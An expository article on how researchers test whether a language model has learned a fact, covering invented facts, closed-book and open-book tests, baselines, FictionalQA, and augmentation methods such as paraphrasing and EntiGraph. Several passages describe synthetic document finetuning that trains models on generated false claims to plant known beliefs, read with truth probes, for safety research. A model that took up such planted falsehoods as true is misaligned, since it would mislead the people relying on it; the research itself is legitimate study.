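# Testing Whether a Language Model Has Learned a Fact: Synthetic Documents, Augmented Articles, and Closed-Book and Open-Book Tests

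## What it means for a language model to know a fact

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). It predicts with a neural network, a web of simple arithmetic units whose connections each have an adjustable strength, or weight. Current models have billions of weights, and training sets their values. The trained model does not include a library of its training documents, but it can often correctly answer when a war began or who wrote a novel. Parametric knowledge is information that a model can use because training stored it in its weights, also called parameters. The survey *Learning to Remember* (2026) also applies "parametric" to temporary states inside the network, but those usually vanish when a conversation ends, and a test of what the model learned in training must exclude them.

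It is hard to tell whether a model has stored a particular fact. The model may answer a question correctly by guessing or by copying from the prompt, the text a user supplies, and it may answer incorrectly because it fails to retrieve a fact it has stored. Researchers therefore often use a fact that the model cannot have seen before. They write documents that contain the fact, train the model on them, and then ask it questions.

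### How training stores a fact

Suppose a training document contains the sentence "Settlers founded Orrisdene in 1823," where Orrisdene is an invented town. When the network reaches the word "in", it assigns a probability to every token that might follow. Training then computes a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually follows, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Treating the year as a single token, the loss is about 5.3 if the network gave "1823" one chance in 200, and about 0.7 if it gave it one chance in two. The year gets into the weights because having it there makes the text easier to predict, without anyone labeling the sentence as a fact about a town.

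Researchers are still working out where a model stores a fact. A common account treats certain layers of the network as a lookup table that takes a subject and a relation and returns the matching attribute. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) prove that a small network can instead store all of a subject's attributes in the string of numbers that represents the subject, with a later layer only selecting the one needed to answer the question. When they froze that layer and supplied suitable representations for an entirely new set of facts, it still selected the correct attributes. Their main experiments used small networks and artificial facts, so large models may well do something messier. Neither account provides a routine way to look up a founding year in a large model's weights, so most tests rely on asking the model questions.

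Language models rarely lack the capacity to store a fact. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random strings, which have no pattern to learn and can only be memorised, and estimated a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing a year drawn from a thousand equally likely candidates takes about ten bits, or the capacity of about three parameters, although a real network probably spreads the information over many more.

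A language model is trained in several stages, and it can learn a new fact in any of them. Pretraining comes first and is by far the largest. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the open model Olmo 3 was pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained on 100 billion tokens of selected material and another 50 or 100 billion to prepare it for long documents. Post-training then taught it to follow instructions and to reason in steps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise describes pretraining as supplying the broad base of information and post-training as refining the model for use.

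Continued pretraining gives an already pretrained model more next-word training on new documents. Finetuning is a looser term for any further training on a smaller, targeted dataset, often one of questions with example answers. The training computation is much the same in both, but the difference in data matters for a knowledge test. A model trained on documents about Orrisdene must turn a statement into an answer, whereas a model finetuned on the question "When did settlers found Orrisdene?" has already been trained on the test question.

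Full finetuning adjusts every weight. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is cheaper: it freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to some of them. If *W* is a grid of weights with *d* rows and *k* columns, LoRA replaces it with

*W* + *BA*,

where *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns, and *r*, the rank, is a small number that the researcher chooses (a scaling constant is left out here). A grid of 4,096 by 4,096 has about 16.8 million weights; a LoRA correction of rank 16 has about 131,000.

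Because LoRA trains so few numbers, capacity can become a problem. In *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026), Back, Lee and colleagues trained adapters of rank 2 to 1,024 on fictional telephone numbers and false versions of familiar facts. Adapters of higher rank held more, but all eventually saturated, the lowest ranks first. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) adds that LoRA is more sensitive than full finetuning to the learning rate, the size of each weight adjustment. A model that fails a test after LoRA training may therefore have had too small an adapter or a badly chosen setting, so its failure is weak evidence that the documents were at fault.

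### Reciting, answering, using and reading

A language model might appear to know when Orrisdene began because it can repeat a training document word for word, answer a question about the date, use the date in another task, or find the date in a passage in the prompt.

Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025), in *FictionalQA*, give working definitions of the first two. They test *verbatim memorisation* by supplying the beginning of a training text and checking whether the model continues it exactly. They test *factual memorisation* by asking questions about facts that the model has seen only inside documents. Models trained on structured lists of invented facts soon memorised the lists but improved least on the questions. Training on news stories, blog posts and other varied documents about the same events helped more. The comparison is imperfect because there were only 100 lists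 and training repeated each of them far more often than the other documents. Still, it shows that predicting a text almost perfectly does not guarantee that a model can answer questions about its content.

A model that can recite a fact may still fail to answer a question about it. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Recitation-Augmented Language Models*, give the example of a student who cannot name the tenth decimal of π but can recite the digits and count along. They prompted models to recite a relevant passage from memory before answering. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the accuracy of OpenAI's Codex rose from 31.5% to 35.8% with no change to its weights. *Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?* (2021) had already found that models have difficulty both remembering the details and answering from them.

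In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) distinguish encoding a fact from knowing it. A model *encodes* a fact if it can usually complete it in at least one prompt that restores the original surrounding text. It *knows* the fact only if it can usually answer all four of a set of questions that vary the wording and reverse the relation, such as asking where a band played its first concert and which band played its first concert at that club. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. GPT-5 and Gemini 3, leading models at the time, encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 25–33% without writing out intermediate reasoning, so a single poorly chosen question can evidently miss much of what a model has stored.

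A model that can recall a fact may still fail to use it. For example, it may give 1823 when asked for the year Orrisdene was founded but get wrong whether Orrisdene's bicentenary fell before or after 2020. Chained questions, such as one about the mother of somebody's wife, pose the same problem, since a model may know who the wife is and who her mother is but fail to combine the two facts. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that a network needs much more capacity to answer such questions in a single pass than it does if it can write down the intermediate name.

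A model needs almost no stored facts to read an answer from its prompt. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes models trained on anonymised text so that they learn to work from supplied evidence without absorbing facts. Without a passage to read, a three-billion-parameter model of this kind scored 3.8% on LAMA, a standard set of factual queries, while its ordinary counterpart scored 40.3%.

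### Where the closed-book and open-book tests come from

Closed-book and open-book tests for language models are named after student exams. In a closed-book test, the model must answer questions from its weights alone, with no source text in the prompt. In an open-book test, the questions are the same, but the prompt for each one also includes a passage containing the answer.

Early tests of stored facts had models fill in blanks instead of answering questions. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the LAMA probe, which gave a model sentences such as "Dante was born in [Mask]" and checked how highly it ranked the right word. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, used ordinary questions and named the task "closed-book question answering". They finetuned T5, a Google model that had learned to fill in missing stretches of text,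 on questions and answers, and gave it no access to the documents that other systems could search. Larger versions scored higher. On the TriviaQA test set, the 220-million-parameter version got 29.1% right and the 11-billion-parameter version got 50.1%, or 60.5% after extra training on filling in names and dates.

Roberts and colleagues used "open-book" for systems that first had to find the relevant text in a large collection. They used "reading comprehension" for the easier task of answering from a supplied passage. Tests of a planted fact usually supply the passage, so the "open-book" score in such a test does not measure how well the model can find it.

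How much of T5's success was knowledge from pretraining? Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, compared the test questions in three popular datasets with the questions used for finetuning. About 30% of the test questions had a near-duplicate in the training set, usually differing by a word or two, and roughly 60–70% of the answers occurred there too. Splitting the Natural Questions test set accordingly gave these percentages of exactly correct answers:

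| System | Question repeated from training | New question, answer seen in training | Neither seen in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion-in-Decoder (open-book) | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
| T5, 11 billion parameters (closed-book) | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| BART (closed-book) | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |

BART, a smaller model, had in effect memorised question-and-answer pairs. A program that found the most similar training question and returned its answer scored slightly higher than BART overall, 26.7% against 26.5%. Some of the fall in scores from left to right is probably due to harder questions. Common answers such as countries appear less often in the last column, and the open-book system's score falls too. But its score falls to about half, while T5's falls to an eighth. Most of the apparent recall of facts about the world in these closed-book scores was recall of the finetuning set.

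The same overlap can affect methods that involve no training. In *Context Generation Improves Open Domain Question Answering*, Su, Patwary and colleagues (2022) had a model write a background passage before answering each question. This raised its closed-book TriviaQA score from 55.3% to 68.6%, level with a system that searched Wikipedia. However, their prompts included the most similar training questions with their answers, and about a third of TriviaQA's test questions have near-duplicates in the training set, so some of the gain may have come from those near-duplicates.

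### The basic experiment

An invented fact removes much of this uncertainty, because the researcher controls everywhere it appears. The researcher varies whether the model has trained on the documents about Orrisdene and whether the prompt includes a passage about the town. The question is always the same: "In what year did settlers found Orrisdene?"

| | No passage in the prompt (closed-book) | Passage in the prompt (open-book) |
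|---|---|---|
| **Not trained on the documents** | The model has to guess; "1823" is luck or a leak | The model can copy "1823" from the passage |
| **Trained on the documents** | "1823" most likely comes from the new training | "1823" may come from the passage, the weights or both |

A model that has neither been trained on the documents nor given a passage should answer that it has never heard of the town. It may instead guess a plausible year, and over hundreds of invented towns a few such guesses will be right. The score in this cell is the baseline, and it is not always close to zero. *ContinuousBench* (2026), a benchmark for checking whether a model can still learn anything from privacy-protected synthetic text, has two sets of questions. On the Geminon set, a four-billion-parameter model scored 1.1% before training on the source documents and 96.4% afterwards. On the news set, it went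 from 14.1% to 70.4%. Training on the news documents therefore accounts for about 56 points, and quoting only the 70.4% would overstate the effect.

The next step is to train the model on the documents and ask again without a passage. If it answers 1823, the training is the obvious source, but the model may have learned only to say 1823 whenever a question mentions a founding. *The Future of Facts* (2026) checks for this with control questions. After teaching a model about an invented cure, the paper also asks it what penicillin cures and counts the answer as an error if it mentions the invented disease.

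Giving the untrained model a passage with the question tests whether it can read the passage and whether the question makes sense. A model that misses 1823 when the sentence is in front of it would probably miss it closed-book too, even if its weights contained the date. In *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), access to the sources raised GPT-4's score on questions about a collection of stories and articles from 51.3% closed-book to 86.1%. GPT-4 may have seen some of these published texts in training, however, so the 51.3% is not a clean baseline.

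The last cell, training plus passage, is the hardest to interpret because either source could supply the year. *NanoKnow* (Gu, Jedidi and Lin, 2026) comes close to filling all four cells with real facts. It uses nanochat, a family of small models with fully public pretraining data, and sorts questions by whether the answer occurred in that data. On Natural Questions, the official 1.9-billion-parameter version answered 19.6% of the "seen" questions closed-book and 0.8% of the "unseen" ones. Adding a passage raised the "seen" score to 46.8%. Even with a passage, the models did better on questions whose answers they had seen, which Gu and colleagues take as a sign that stored and supplied knowledge complement each other. That may be so, but the unseen questions are different questions and could be harder to answer from a passage. Using the same question in all four cells, as with Orrisdene,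 avoids this problem.

The difference between the two closed-book cells is the effect of training. The difference across a row is the open-closed gap, which is the open-book score minus the closed-book score on the same questions. Interpreting this gap takes some care.

### Why researchers want to know

The most practical reason is that models go out of date. Roberts and colleagues warned in 2020 that ordinary training does not guarantee that a model will learn a given fact, so anyone who updates a model with new documents needs to check. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) trained six models on web pages from after their original cutoff dates and counted how many answers changed. For one seven-billion-parameter model, 25.3% of answers to true-or-false questions about later events went from wrong to right and 13.1% from right to wrong, a net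 gain of 12.2 points. Some of the changes in both directions must come from guessing, because each question has only two possible answers.

Other researchers study memory itself, and need facts whose appearances in training they can count exactly. Safety researchers also build models with known beliefs to test methods for detecting what a model believes. They often use synthetic document finetuning (SDF), which trains a model on many generated documents that all treat a chosen claim as true.

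The remaining use is to test whether a model lacks knowledge its developer doesn't want it to have, such as private records or instructions for making a weapon. The developer may filter the training data or attempt unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, that knowledge. The developer hopes the model's closed-book score will then match that of a model that never saw the documents. A low score on a few direct questions is poor evidence that the knowledge is absent, because Calderon and colleagues found that models encoded many facts they could not recall. The models could recall some of those facts when allowed to reason before answering.

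## Choosing facts the model cannot already know

A closed-book score is evidence of learning only if the model could not have known or guessed the answer before training. *What happens when you train models on false facts*, a post on the forum LessWrong, unintentionally illustrates the problem. It trained two Llama 3 models on 60,000 synthetic documents about MakeMake II, an invented dwarf planet supposedly discovered in 2024. It measured belief with a truth probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) to separate true statements from false ones. Before this training, the probe already gave the claim a probability of 0.94 in the smaller model and 0.85 in the larger one. Training raised these probabilities by only 0.05 and 0.09. For false baking instructions, the probabilities started at 0.27 and 0.09 and rose by 0.53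 and 0.38.

Neither model can have read about MakeMake II. But the post's reference statement was only that a new dwarf planet had been discovered in 2024, which is easy to believe without any documents. The planet's name would have been much harder to guess. The researcher therefore has to choose a new fact and ask about the part of it that nobody could predict.

### Five sources of facts

| Source | What it controls | What it leaves open |
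|---|---|---|
| Invented biographies | Answers drawn at random, so the researcher can calculate the odds of a lucky guess | Formulaic text, unlike most real documents |
| Invented events | No real document describes them | A language model usually writes them, and another model may guess its choices |
| News from after the training cutoff | Real documents about events the model should not have seen | Some outcomes are predictable, and newer models will have seen the news |
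| Obscure books | Long, human-written prose | The text, or a discussion of it, may be in the training data |
| False versions of real facts | The researcher knows which answer the new one has to replace | The model may learn the claim and still prefer what it knew before |

Invented biographies make it easy to calculate how well a model could do by guessing. If a program draws each person's birth year at random from 100 candidates, no method of guessing can be expected to get more than 1% right. Using obscure books does not guarantee such a low score. GPT-4 could already answer, closed-book, about half the questions on the stories and articles in the QuALITY reading test.

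False versions of real facts are suitable for studying how to overwrite a model's beliefs, but less so for measuring how well it learns something new, because its existing knowledge interferes. For example, *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) used documents in which Kansas voters accept an abortion ban that they actually rejected. *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (Zheng, Shao and colleagues, 2026) examined two standard collections of altered facts, MQuAKE-CF and CounterFact. The subject and its original answer appeared together in at least 1,000 Wikipedia articles in 38% of MQuAKE-CF cases and 10% of CounterFact cases. One alteration moves the United Kingdom from Europe to Oceania, which leaves a question about the next European football championship without a sensible answer. After finetuning on alterations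 to such well-documented pairs, Llama 3.1 8B answered only 17.86% of questions about related facts correctly. *Believe It or Not* (2025) also found that implausible claims need more training documents.

Zheng and colleagues instead invented events for the years 2030 to 2035, including elections, typhoons and a football World Cup. People checked the events for contradictions and edited about 35% of the entities. These facts conflict with little that a model has already learned. However, when Llama 3.1 8B used methods that retrieve relevant facts and put them in the prompt, it averaged 17.09% and declined to answer 72.53% of the time. A low score on questions about the future may therefore reflect a tendency to decline such questions more than a lack of knowledge.

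Writing good fiction by hand is slow. *New News* (2025) has just 75 invented news items, with five questions each. The paper reports trying OpenAI models, including o3, but the news they wrote was often too vague to support clear questions, and the questions often contained hidden cues to their answers.

### FictionalQA

Kirchenbauer and colleagues automated the whole process with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. It first wrote 100 *seed events*, which are one-paragraph premises. Each had to use a given year and a few random words, which kept the premises from resembling one another. The instructions ruled out time travel, space travel and other science fiction. GPT-4o then expanded each seed into a "fictsheet", a structured list of people, places, dates, events and reasons. From each fictsheet it wrote 15 documents: five news articles, three social media feeds, three corporate manuals, two encyclopedia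 entries and two blog posts. Each of the 1,500 documents has five questions, for a total of 7,500. One question is where the first pilot test of the "Ring of Silence Protocol" took place, and the answer is Lake Ypsilon.

GPT-4o attempted each question twice, to identify questions that gave away their own answers. In the *blind* attempt it saw only the question, and in the *informed* attempt it also saw the source document. It could reply that it did not know, and it then graded both attempts. The experiments used only the questions that GPT-4o had failed blind, which numbered 3,036 after exact duplicates were removed.

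This filter is useful but imperfect. GPT-4o wrote the questions, answered them and graded the answers. A question could stay in the set even if GPT-4o got it wrong with the document in front of it, so some of the remaining questions may be unanswerable. GPT-4o also had to answer without any options to choose from, whereas the main accuracy test offered four. Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, got about 31% of the multiple-choice questions right before it had seen any of the fiction, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing.

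The training experiments used Llama and Gemma models of up to eight billion parameters that had only been pretrained. Each training batch was about 5% fiction and 95% ordinary web text. With 50% or 100% fiction, the models seemed to go straight to verbatim memorisation. At 5%, they at first got better at predicting both the training documents and unseen documents about the same events. After more repetition, they got worse at predicting the unseen documents and became able to reproduce the last 50 tokens of training documents exactly. They could almost never do this before training, and never learned to do it for documents outside the training set. The useful period for learning facts thus came within the first few passes through the documents, before the strongest models could recite them all.

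But were the models learning facts during that period? To check, Kirchenbauer and colleagues withheld every document about a third of the events and then asked questions about all of them. Llama 3.1 8B scored as follows:

| Questions | Before training | After training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,984 about events in the training documents | 31.9% | 45.3% | 13.4 |
| 1,052 about withheld events | 30.5% | 43.4% | 12.9 |

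The gains differ by half a point, well within chance variation for this many questions. A model trained on web text alone did not improve, so the fiction caused the gains, but models trained on the fiction improved almost as much on events they had never read about. Kirchenbauer and colleagues conclude that the models learned mainly "distributionally", by picking up general patterns in the fiction, rather than "atomically", fact by fact.

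Some of those patterns came from the answer choices. The phrase "Western and Eastern" was an option in nearly a third of the questions, and the untrained model often ranked it first. Among the questions that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards, it had stopped choosing that phrase in 26% of those about trained events and 30% of those about withheld events. The models also seem to have learned some facts, since those trained on documents about every event scored higher than those trained on documents about two thirds of the events. Even so, better knowledge of the events can't fully explain why varied documents worked better than structured lists in these experiments.

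Kirchenbauer and colleagues report that it was hard to make the fiction both realistic and varied. GPT-4o produced many duplicate questions, and documents about separate events may overlap more than intended. One question about an entrepreneur lists the similar names Lila Sorvino, Dr. Lila Harrington and Lillian Abbott as possible answers. The researchers looked for shared names and words that might explain the gains on withheld events, but found no more overlap there than elsewhere.

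Other questions were too vague. In one about what a diary came to symbolise, "shared suffering" is marked right and "shared suffering and humanity" is marked wrong. Such cases may help explain why even the largest models levelled off at around 50%. Another question, about who discovered the "Waterfall Whisper" phenomenon, has an obviously wrong option, the word "tie". The dataset now has a second set of answer choices, written by GPT-5 mini and tested with four blind and four informed attempts per question, but the published experiments use the first set. It is unknown whether a model would learn anything from documents like these in a full pretraining run, where they might be 0.0005% of the data instead of 5%.

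### News from after the cutoff

Real news has the variety that generated fiction lacks. For *TiEBe*, Almeida, Bonás and colleagues (2025) started with Wikipedia's yearly lists of notable events for 22 countries and the world as a whole, from 2015 to April 2025. They collected the news articles and other sources cited for each event and had DeepSeek-V3 write questions from them. This produced 17,370 questions in English, and translations brought the total to 23,446.

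Nine models did about equally well on events from each period up to 2022. On events from 2023 to 2025, their accuracy fell and most refused to answer more often, as expected from their cutoff dates. GPT-4.1 beat the older GPT-4o by 14 points overall but by only 2 points on events before 2023. Models also miss questions about older events, so a wrong answer does not show that an event is new to a model. On events before 2023, accuracy for some countries was as much as 40 points below accuracy for the United States.

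Abonizio, Almeida and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime*, used TiEBe for a training experiment. They chose Llama 2, whose pretraining data ended in September 2022, and used four questions on each of 117 articles from 2023 and 2024. The untrained model's closed-book score served as the floor and its open-book score as the ceiling.

Abonizio and colleagues used facts that were new to Llama 2, but their training texts could still leak the test questions. GPT-4o wrote the test questions in their version of the dataset and some of the additional training texts, including questions and answers about the articles. Removing the question-and-answer texts lowered the score sharply when GPT-4o had written the training material, and less when Llama 2 had. The researchers suspect that GPT-4o wrote training questions similar to its test questions.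 Using different models to write the training documents and the test reduces this risk.

A model can also guess the answer to a question about a recent event. *LLMLagBench* (2025), a benchmark that estimates when a model's knowledge ends, excludes scheduled events and anything answerable from general knowledge. But one of its questions is which of two players won a tennis semi-final, and a model that knows nothing about the match has a 50% chance of being right. Grading also adds errors. A model that has not learned of the boxer George Foreman's death in March 2025 may reply that he is still alive, and an automatic grader may give that reasonable but wrong answer a high mark.

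A researcher can also ask the model directly what it knows. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) needed false claims about events unknown to its model, so it first asked the model when each of 20 events had happened and what it could recall about them. Only eight events passed this check. The model then judged 800 false claims about those eight and gave a basis for each verdict. It lacked a reliable basis for only 17% of the claims about the 2024 World Economic Forum, because conspiracy theories about the forum are much older than that meeting. In the final set of 240 false claims, the model had no basis for judging 108, while general knowledge was enough to refute 122. A model's account of its own reasoning may be wrong, but the results show that the model could often judge a claim about a new event without any news of it.

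A weak model can pass a contamination check because it answers everything badly. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tests models trained on historical text with 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025, and treats correct answers about events after a model's cutoff as signs of leaked data. It notes that the check works only if the model can recall events from before the cutoff. Researchers also cannot make a model ignorant by telling it to ignore what it knows. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) told models to disregard everything after the start of 2023 and found that this did not reproduce real ignorance in their forecasts.

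TiEBe's questions concern what really happened, but a tester might also want a false version of each event, perhaps to check whether a model can pick out the true one. News makes this harder because events are often reported for being surprising, and the false version can then seem more plausible than the true one. For example, one headline quoted by Abonizio and colleagues concerns Ukraine's surprise incursion into Russian territory. A model whose data ended in 2022 might well rate a false report that Ukrainian troops had stayed out of Russia as likelier than the truth. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) and *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) build questions around this effect. Each question has one answer for a model that knows about a disruption, such as a cancellation, and another for a model that doesn't.

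Suppose an untrained model picks the true version of such events 20% of the time. If training raises this to 50%, the score is no better than chance, but it is a gain of 30 points. If the researcher trains on the false versions instead, the model will already pick them 80% of the time before training starts. It is safer to test both versions before and after training and report the change than to rely on pairs of true and false versions to which the untrained model assigns equal probability. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) found that models' probabilities do not reliably separate impossible events from merely unlikely ones.

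### The baselines every study needs

The first baseline is the untrained model's score on the same questions in the same format. The theoretical chance rate can't replace this score. Llama 3.1 8B started above chance on FictionalQA, and an untrained model could start below chance on New News because many of its questions include a wrong option that looks like the best answer to anyone who hasn't read the news.

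The second is a model trained on unrelated documents of the same style and length, which shows what further training does regardless of the facts. The LessWrong post on false facts shows why style matters. It measured how far apart the probe placed plainly true and plainly false statements. In the eight-billion-parameter model, the difference was 0.88 before training and shrank by an average of 0.15 after training on false facts. The post attributes this change to falsehood, because training on two neutral or truthful datasets left the difference almost unchanged. But training on a third control dataset, of mathematics, shrank it by 0.13, so an unfamiliar kind of text could explain much of the effect. A closer control would have been documents from the same generator, in the same genres, about something true.

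The third is a set of held-out questions about facts that never appeared in training. If *T* is the score on trained facts and *H* the score on held-out facts, the learning specific to the trained facts is

(*T* after − *T* before) − (*H* after − *H* before).

For FictionalQA this gives the half point, whereas using the first baseline alone would have given a gain of 13.4. The researcher should choose the held-out facts at random, and can also train a second model on those facts while withholding the others, so that every question tests a trained fact for one model and a held-out fact for the other. It must also be impossible to work out the held-out answers from the training documents. Otherwise, real learning will raise *H*, and the subtraction will understate what the model learned.

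## Turning one article into many training documents

A researcher often has only one article that contains a new fact. The obvious approach is to train the model on that article repeatedly. In *From Style to Facts*, Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025) used LoRA to train Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro on 259 Wikipedia articles, passing through them 40 times. The articles covered weather and sport in 2024, after the model's November 2023 cutoff. The model then correctly answered 11% of questions about single facts, such as the heat index in the Philippine town of Iba on 28 April 2024.

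Suppose the only article about the town of Orrisdene describes its river, then its mill, and then mentions that settlers founded the town in 1823. Each time the model trains on the article, the same few hundred words come before "1823", and the model can use any of them to predict the date. A question about the founding date contains the town's name but almost none of those words. The model may therefore complete the article's sentence correctly and still get the question wrong.

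Researchers get much higher scores by having a language model, the generator, write many *augmented articles*, which are rewritten or expanded versions of the source that keep its facts. It isn't obvious why this helps, since the new texts should add no information.

### Invented biographies

*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023) provides early controlled evidence. Their program generated 100,000 fictional people and randomly chose each one's birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer. The employer determined the city where the person worked. The program then wrote a six-sentence biography of each person, using one of about 50 templates for each sentence.

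Allen-Zhu and Li trained small language models from scratch on all the biographies. They finetuned the models on questions and answers about half of the people and tested them on the other half. The finetuning taught the models how to answer such questions without revealing any of the tested answers, so it avoided the overlap that had inflated T5's scores.

When each person had one biography, with the six facts always in the same order, the models memorised the text but could answer almost no questions about the people in the test, and in the worst cases accuracy was zero. Larger models, longer pretraining and different finetuning settings did not fix this. Accuracy rose sharply when the program wrote several differently worded biographies of each person or shuffled the sentences.

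To see why, Allen-Zhu and Li used probes to find where in a biography the model's activations revealed each fact. After training on varied biographies, a probe could read nearly all of a person's details from the activations at the name. After training on single biographies, the details depended on both the name and the words after it, but a question contains only the name.

When the program wrote several varied biographies for only some of the people, whom Allen-Zhu and Li call celebrities, accuracy also rose for people with just one biography. Training on varied text seems to give a model a way of storing facts that it also uses for facts that appear in only one form.

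The timing of the questions mattered too. When the models trained on the biographies and half of the questions together from the start, they correctly answered 86.6% of the remaining questions, even with one biography per person. The figure was 77.7% with more natural biographies written by a Llama model. These models had at most a few hundred million parameters and trained only on the invented data. A large pretrained model has already trained on many questions, so it may learn somewhat more from repetition than they did, as Gemini's 11% suggests.

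### Paraphrases and questions

The simplest augmented article is a paraphrase. In *PASTA* (2026), Yamamoto and Kawahara instruct the generator to change the word order, sentence order and style and to substitute synonyms, but to keep names, numbers and dates the same. With a second prompt, the generator writes questions and answers about the article. Each question must make sense without the article, so the generator should write "In what year did settlers found Orrisdene?" rather than "When did they found it?"

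Yamamoto and Kawahara tested their method on 128 short Japanese entertainment news articles from May to July 2024. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, whose data ended in December 2023. For each article, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini wrote 200 paraphrases and 50 question-answer pairs. One round of training had three stages:

1. Continued pretraining on the paraphrases.
2. Finetuning on the questions and answers.
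3. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one answer over another. Here it favoured the generator's answer over the model's own.

The generator then wrote new questions to test the model, and these became the training questions for the next round.

Accuracy rose from 2% before training to 54% after one round, and peaked at 68% over seven rounds. With 500 questions per article instead of 50, it reached 82% after two rounds. Without the paraphrase stage, the best score was 32%. Cutting the number of paraphrases by 90% lowered the best score only to 63%, while the same cut to the questions lowered it to 49%. Both paraphrases and questions were evidently needed, but the number of questions mattered more. Each score comes from a sample of 100 questions and has a margin of error of up to ten points, so only the large differences are meaningful.

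### EntiGraph

A generator soon runs out of new ways to paraphrase a short text. In *Synthetic Continued Pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2025) get more variety with a method called EntiGraph. The generator lists the people, places, concepts and other entities in a document, then takes two or three at a time and writes about how they are related in that document. For example, it lists "fluoride" and "enamel" from an article about American dentistry and writes a passage about the part the two play in the article's argument. A list of 30 entities contains 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three, so even a short article can produce hundreds of distinct documents. Yang and colleagues used every pair and some of the groups of three.

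Yang and colleagues started with the QuALITY collection of 265 articles and short books, about 1.3 million tokens. They used GPT-4 to generate 455 million tokens from it, a 350-fold expansion. They then trained Llama 3 8B on this generated text twice, mixing in about 10% ordinary web text to limit forgetting. They tested the model on QuALITY's 4,609 four-option questions. Many of the questions were written for readers who had the article at hand, so the researchers added the article's title and author to each one.

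| Llama 3 8B | Closed-book | With retrieved passages |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 39.49% | 60.35% |
| Trained on the original texts | 38.15% | – |
| Trained on the EntiGraph documents | 56.22% | 62.60% |

Training on the originals slightly lowered the score. Yang and colleagues suggest that repeating such a narrow set of texts may have harmed the model's general English, and that the texts were too uniform to teach much. Paraphrasing improved accuracy, but much more slowly than EntiGraph did. The researchers stopped the paraphrase run at 38 million tokens because the gap was already clear, so the two methods can't be compared at 455 million.

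EntiGraph's closed-book gain of 16.73 points is 80% of the 20.86 points that the untrained model gained from retrieval. The retrieval system found the right article for 99.63% of the questions, but the untrained model still got about four in ten wrong. A model that made better use of the same passages would have gained more from retrieval, which would have lowered the 80% figure. EntiGraph also raised accuracy from 48.26% to 53.87% on a smaller and more technical source, 15 lecture transcripts from online courses.

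### Why the gains slow down

Yang and colleagues fitted a curve to the closed-book scores, with *x* standing for millions of synthetic tokens. With its numbers rounded, the curve is

accuracy ≈ 64.55 − 13.84 × 0.9989^*x* − 8.47 × 0.896^*x* − 3.93 × 0.055^*x*

It gives these values:

| Synthetic tokens | Accuracy on the fitted curve |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 42.9% |
| 10 million | 48.0% |
| 100 million | 52.2% |
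| 455 million | 56.2% |

Each tenfold increase in text adds four or five points. The researchers derived the form of this curve from a simple mathematical model, in which a document is a set of entities and some of the links between them. The source contains any particular link with probability *p*. In this scheme, a language model learns every link in its training text and infers no others.

To produce a synthetic document, the generator picks two entities at random and looks for a chain of links from the first to the second. If it finds a chain, it writes a direct link from the first entity to every other entity on it. Suppose one sentence in the Orrisdene article names the town's founder and another names the founder's home village. No sentence in the article connects the town to the village, but a synthetic document about the two does, so a model trained on that document doesn't have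 to infer the connection.

If each new document has probability *q* of including a certain link, the chance that *t* documents have all missed it is (1 − *q*)^*t*. Links that lie on many chains have a high *q* and turn up early. Others turn up only when the generator happens to pick one particular pair. As the easy links run out, more and more of each new document repeats what the model already knows. Over all the links, this gives

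accuracy ≈ *p* + *C* (1 − Σ *μ*ₖ (1 − *a*ₖ)^*t*),

where the *a*ₖ are the different values of *q*, *μ*ₖ is the share of connectable pairs with each value, and *C* is approximately the share of all pairs that some chain connects. Accuracy first rises in proportion to the number of documents, then more slowly, and finally levels off. Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in an earlier version of *Synthetic Continued Pretraining*, describe the process as filling in everything that a reader could deduce from the source. A fact that nobody could deduce from it stays out of reach, however many documents the generator writes.

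This is a plausible account of the slowdown, but the close fit is weak support for it. The fitted formula has seven adjustable numbers and could match almost any smooth curve that flattens out. Its ceiling of 64.5% is an extrapolation well beyond the data. The mathematical model also leaves out Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that paraphrases help. In this model they should not, because a paraphrase adds no new links.

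### Active Reading

In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) have the generator propose study strategies suited to each document, whereas EntiGraph applies the same two prompts to every document. The generator might put the events on a timeline, relate a new fact to familiar ones or quiz itself. It applies each strategy separately, and the results become training documents. In a task-specific version, the prompt also describes the coming test, such as a trivia competition, and the generator produces likely questions and strategies for learning that kind of material.

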